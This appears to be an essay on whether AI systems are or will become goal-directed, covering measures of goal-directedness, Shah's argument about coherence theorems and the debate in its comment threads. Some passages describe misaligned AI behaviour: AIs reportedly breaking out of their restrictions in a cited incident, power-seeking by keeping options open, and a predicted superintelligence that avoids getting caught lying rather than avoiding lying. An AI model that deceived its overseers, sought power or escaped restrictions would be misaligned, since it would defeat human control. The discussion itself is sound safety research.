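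This is suggestive, but the real grid accounted for the moves better than the reconstructed one in nearly every condition. An open grid often has two optimal moves out of four, so some mistaken moves would be optimal on a faulty map by chance. Reading information out of a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's choices only by altering its internal activity in all layers at once, and they leave open whether the information they read out causes those choices.

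### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system and can't reveal an underlying property of the system.

Some of their counterexamples to MEG are weak. If the grid contains no cheese, they say, wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. If the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, nobody can tell whether it wanted to. In both cases the mouse's moves don't affect the outcome, so MEG is 0 for every policy. This seems right, because the moves provide no evidence either way.

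Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. In a grid with a single piece of yellow cheese, all these goals predict the same moves. They also object that MEG treats the rest of the world as a fixed background. When two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes a score hard to compute, but it doesn't prove that there is nothing to measure. The difficulty matters for AI systems that deal with people and with each other.

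Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a network helps to identify its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This is evidence against the idea that goals can be read directly from weights. It is less of a problem for Arghal and colleagues, whose probe decodes locations rather than goals, and does so from activity during a task.

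A measure can be relative to a chosen set of goals and still be objective. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, but neither speed is a matter of opinion. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG depends heavily on which variables the researcher chooses, and that it measures the evidence those variables provide. But two researchers who agree on the environment, the policy and the set of utility functions will get the same MEG. Dennett similarly rejects the phrase "in the eye of the beholder", and he allows that several patterns can be objectively present in the same behavior.

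So the argument defeats the unqualified claim that the mouse has a goal-directedness of 0.69, but not a relative measure. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that relative measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

The remaining problem for predicting catastrophe is that several goals can fit the same behavior equally well. A more exact score on the original CoinRun levels would not have shown which goal the agents would follow once the coin moved. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, where a dangerous action does no harm. They concede that the simulations would have to anticipate how people will use AI systems in the future.

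## Whether coherence arguments show that AI will have goals

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah argues that coherence arguments can't show in advance that a superintelligent AI must have goals. If they could, nobody would need to measure how goal-directed it is. He accepts that such an AI will look to people like an expected utility maximizer, but he thinks this implies almost nothing about what it will do.

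### A utility function for every policy

Shah's proof is very short. Take any policy, and for each history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step. No agent can do better, so the policy maximizes U. The proof assumes nothing about the policy, so it applies to every possible agent.

Shah's twitching robot perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to each movement the robot makes and 0 to anything else it might have done. No series of trades can leave it with a loss, but it still isn't goal-directed in any ordinary sense.

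A commenter objected that a twitching robot might still be dangerous, because it can't twitch if it breaks down and so might gather resources to protect itself. Shah replied that this would be a different robot, one trying to twitch as much as possible. His is just a random number generator connected to some motors. If it breaks down, U must have assigned 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment. Another commenter called this kind of function the "Texas sharpshooter" utility function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

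A commenter who had co-written a paper that Shah cites pointed out that the formula can fail if an episode can end early. Suppose the policy's first action is to press a stop button, which ends the episode with 1 point. An agent that leaves the button alone scores 0 for that step, but the episode continues. If it then follows the policy for two more steps, it scores 2 points instead of 1, so the policy doesn't maximize U. The solution is to keep U at 0 for the rest of the episode after any deviation. Shah agreed. He had been assuming that episodes never end, in which case he thought either version works.

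Shah argues that a twitching robot could be intelligent, at least in principle, so the example can't be dismissed for lack of intelligence. The robot might have an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about many outcomes, without any of this affecting its movements. Anyone who denies that this is intelligence has made having goals part of the definition. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about people and doesn't follow from a theorem.

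### What the theorem says

Shah later explained the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way of describing choices compactly, which gives it content even if every policy maximizes some utility function. Ten possible outcomes form 45 pairs, so a complete record of an agent's choices between them has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. An agent may also have to choose between lotteries, and there are infinitely many ways to assign probabilities to ten outcomes. According to the theorem, if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers are enough to determine all of these choices, but the theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are.

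Shah then imagines a world without chance, which an AI can predict perfectly. AI would presumably be just as risky there, but it would never face a lottery, so the theorem would require little more than transitivity, meaning that if the AI chooses A over B and B over C, it chooses A over C. Shah thinks an argument that gets from transitivity to catastrophe has gone wrong somewhere.

The construction also affects the claim that a slightly wrong utility function is disastrous. A function over histories could be slightly wrong by giving a 1 instead of a 0 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. Maximizing it might leave him with a sore toe. The worry makes more sense for functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality. But Shah thinks that functions of this kind all lead to goal-directed behavior, so anyone who starts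 with them has already assumed that the AI has goals.

### Histories and world states

The main objection to Shah's proof is that it uses the wrong kind of utility function, one that can depend on the whole history. With such a function, the fruit trader who paid three cents to get back its own apple may have liked trading in a circle. A commenter suggested considering only functions of the world state, where the state includes no record of past actions. The trader then ends up with the same apple and less money, and a preference for trading in a circle can no longer explain the loss.

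Shah replied that he would first want to know why an AI should have preferences over world states. There may be good reasons to expect this, such as people wanting goal-directed agents. But anyone with such a reason can already conclude that the AI will be goal-directed, without the coherence argument. He also thinks that snapshots of the world leave out things we care about. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She is back where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

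Whether rewards are assigned to histories or to states greatly affects what a "typical" maximizer does. Alex Turner, who has studied power-seeking mathematically, explained in the comments that if each state gets a random reward and the agent is very far-sighted, the best policy usually steers toward places that keep more final states within reach. Suppose a left door leads to one room, a right door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent will stay forever in whichever room it picks. If the four rooms have independent random rewards, the best room is on the right three times out of four. So most reward functions favor keeping options open, and one that favors twitching is unusual. But suppose the random rewards belong to whole histories, and the agent has the same two actions available at every step, even in a dead end. Each first move then leads to equally many histories, so the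 right door has no advantage.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, agreed in a review of Shah's post that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behavior, but she doubted that Yudkowsky had ever said they did. She read him as arguing that expected utility maximization is the right model for agents already assumed to have goals. Her reading fits "The Basic AI Drives", Steve Omohundro's classic paper on instrumental subgoals. As Shah points out, the paper defines artificial intelligence as something that has goals and derives the rest from there. Shah thought Yudkowsky's intended meaning didn't matter much, because readers came away believing that the theorems imply goals.

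### Pressure toward coherence

Grace accepts that an agent can be coherent without being goal-directed, but she thinks Shah's argument is often taken to show more than this. The proof shows only that coherence doesn't rule out any behavior. Coherence could still make some behaviors much more likely than others.

She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it really has, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior. Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than what it had for $5. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it simply wants its owner to have both a gym membership and money, and weighs these inconsistently from one deal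 to the next, it has a reason to change.

Grace recognizes that it is difficult to define such preferences separately from behavior. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars are doing the same thing, but only the second is likely to leave once its passengers agree.

Grace suggests that an incoherent agent may fix itself, its makers may fix it, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors. She expects the result to resemble the original, with less internal conflict. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen might settle on twelve. It is unlikely to start valuing one precise sequence of trades. It will also waste less and so pursue its aims more effectively, as a company does when it stops cycling through three chief executives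 with different plans.

She doesn't know how strong this pressure is. People still make incoherent choices in the Allais paradox, a pair of decisions between gambles, even though our species has had hundreds of thousands of years to improve. And if a creature has nothing like preferences, the pressure may have nothing to act on.

In the comments, Shah and Grace found that they mostly agreed. Grace distinguished weak goals, where an agent has some drive toward something at least sometimes, from strong goals, where it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence might move an agent from weak goals to strong ones. Shah objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise finds some pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goal-directedness, in systems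 that are already minimally goal-directed.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought that nobody, including Grace, had explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent utility maximizer. Grace tries to explain internal preferences by what the agent tends to do, which brings back Shah's problem. Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and someone could prove theorems about why having more is better. Real people also die if they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points.

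Daniel Kokotajlo replied that if such theorems helped doctors decide whom to treat first, they would be a huge advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed about the doctors, but said nobody should design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible. He thought people who use utilities to reason about the design of advanced AI make a similar mistake.

The two parked cars still differ despite Ngo's objection, but the objection shows why that difference is hard to use for AI. We can recognize it in the cars because we already know what kinds of things people in cars want. With an unfamiliar AI, someone would first have to say which parts of it count as preferences. Fernandez's shortest-program test would avoid this step, but it is hard to apply.

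The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in 2023 and argued that the needed theorems do not exist. He wrote that the theorems people cite either do not concern dominated strategies, constrain only beliefs, or assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

### Competition and usefulness

If coherence doesn't give AI weak goals, they would have to come from something else. Wei Dai suggested one possibility in the comments on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. At least some people pursue goals some of the time, and it is probably possible to build agents that are better at it than people. Some people will be strongly tempted to build such agents, and the most obvious way for everyone else to compete or defend themselves will be to build their own. Unless someone has by then learned how to specify the right goals or found another defense, agents with the wrong goals will end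 up directing the future.

Shah thought this argument left open solutions other than aligning a goal-directed AI. For instance, a commenter guessed that other kinds of AI could stop goal-directed ones from gaining power, especially if the other kinds came first. The reply was that people aren't safe either, and that these AIs might change people's surroundings so quickly that human judgment became unreliable.

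Kosoy also doubted that AI without goals could provide a strong enough defense. Such a defense would need sophisticated long-term plans, and she considered the ability to make them goal-directed almost by definition. Shah answered that Google Maps makes plans but doesn't pursue instrumental subgoals. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works within a model its makers supply, while a generally intelligent system would build its own, and any sophisticated model would imply that resources are useful. That seems true, but an agent can know that resources are useful without trying to get them, as Shah's well-informed twitching robot does.

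Shah discussed economic usefulness in his January 2019 post on whether people will build goal-directed agents. People want AI to help them achieve their goals, so it seems natural to give the AI goals too, but this shows only that the person and the AI together should be directed toward a goal. A person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. Shah didn't claim that this would be safe, since a very powerful planner could probably do a lot of harm in a day. He also acknowledged that if the AI were much more intelligent than its owner, letting it make most decisions would probably be best.

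A better reason to build goal-directed AI is that it can find solutions people haven't thought of. Shah's example is move 37, a surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Goal-directed behavior was one of the few known ways for AI to exceed human performance, but Shah thought it was worth looking for others, such as learning how people reason and then running that reasoning for longer than a person could.

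Both arguments are plausible, and neither depends on a theorem about rationality. But they are about what people will decide to build, and people could decide differently if they understood the danger and had an alternative that worked equally well.

### Training that grades outcomes

Training might also produce goals that nobody chose. In 2019, Shah's best guess was that AI would come to exceed human performance through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to get as much reward as it can. This method seems a lot like scoring actions by their results. But Shah noted that agents at the time mostly repeated what had worked before. They also trained in separate episodes, so he expected that any goals they had would end with the episode.

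A commenter questioned this, suggesting that an agent that learns to value something because it brings reward might keep valuing it in later episodes. The reply was that an agent that spent a whole episode making money for the future would get no reward for it, so training would probably select against such agents. The question matters because the Misspecified Goal argument is about long-term goals.

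Yudkowsky brought up training in a 2026 comment, where he said Shah's post had missed the point. Starting with the circular fruit trader, he argued that training in almost any environment that grades later outcomes will penalize strategies that go in circles. An AI could in theory have a very strong preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would eliminate it. Evolution does much the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. He also cited the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case where AIs were coherent enough to break out of their restrictions.

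One person replied that the argument needs two parts. The first has to explain why the AI would care about outcomes, and the second is the claim that a highly competent AI that does care about them will pursue dangerous instrumental subgoals. Shah's point was only that the first part is necessary, and Yudkowsky had now supplied it by making a claim about training. The person replying thought this was perfectly valid and strongly expected powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees that they will, and this gap might be something alignment researchers can use.

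Part of the disagreement was about what "coherence arguments" means. Another commenter said that the term covers many kinds of argument, including Yudkowsky's, and that Shah's title is therefore false and has misled people. The defender of the title answered that a prediction about how companies will train AI isn't what people have usually meant by the term.

They also argued about a hypothetical play stock market in a high school where none of the students care about ending up with fake money, but they all love making prices briefly show their favorite funny numbers. The defender said that the market would be full of obvious chances for easy profit, and the coherence theorem would fail. The other commenter replied that, with any random variation in how the students traded, those chasing funny numbers would soon run out of money and leave the trading to whoever followed a more coherent procedure.

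The second commenter is right about markets where traders who lose money also lose influence, but that is because these markets reward holding on to money, whatever the students want. Training that grades outcomes is similar, with the grade in place of the money, but training an AI to copy what people do isn't obviously similar.

This difference is central to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence. The essay argues that AI can achieve impressive things in only two practical ways. It can search for actions that bring about outcomes it wants, which is what reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are for, or it can imitate people. The essay predicts that an AI of the first kind will be ruthless by default, turning "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". It argues that imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the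 people they copy aren't. It attributes almost all of language models' abilities to imitation, but predicts that superintelligence will have to rely on pursuing outcomes.

A commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training. Training that grades outcomes is a good reason to expect goals of some kind, even if nobody sets out to build a goal-directed agent. An optimist might say that an AI which starts by imitating people could keep humanlike goals as it gets better at achieving them. How long-term an AI's goals will be, and how much of what it learned from imitation will survive, depends on the details of the training.

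### Shah's later view

Shah stood by his post a year after writing it. He said many people had responded that he missed the point of the arguments about utility maximization, and that he had left that point out on purpose. In the post, he claims only that arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions rather than provable theorems, not that they are wrong.

In his discussion with Kosoy, Shah said he had become more open to the idea that deep reinforcement learning could lead to advanced AI. This made him think powerful AI was more likely to be goal-directed, though it still wasn't clear to him that such training produces goal-directed systems. In 2021 he told Grace that, on balance, he agreed it was fair to assume a superintelligent AI would care about things. But he said this seemed to depend on how people built the AI, and he questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything.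 He thought people would probably build goal-directed agents, but that the theorems "simply describe how a goal-directed agent should think".
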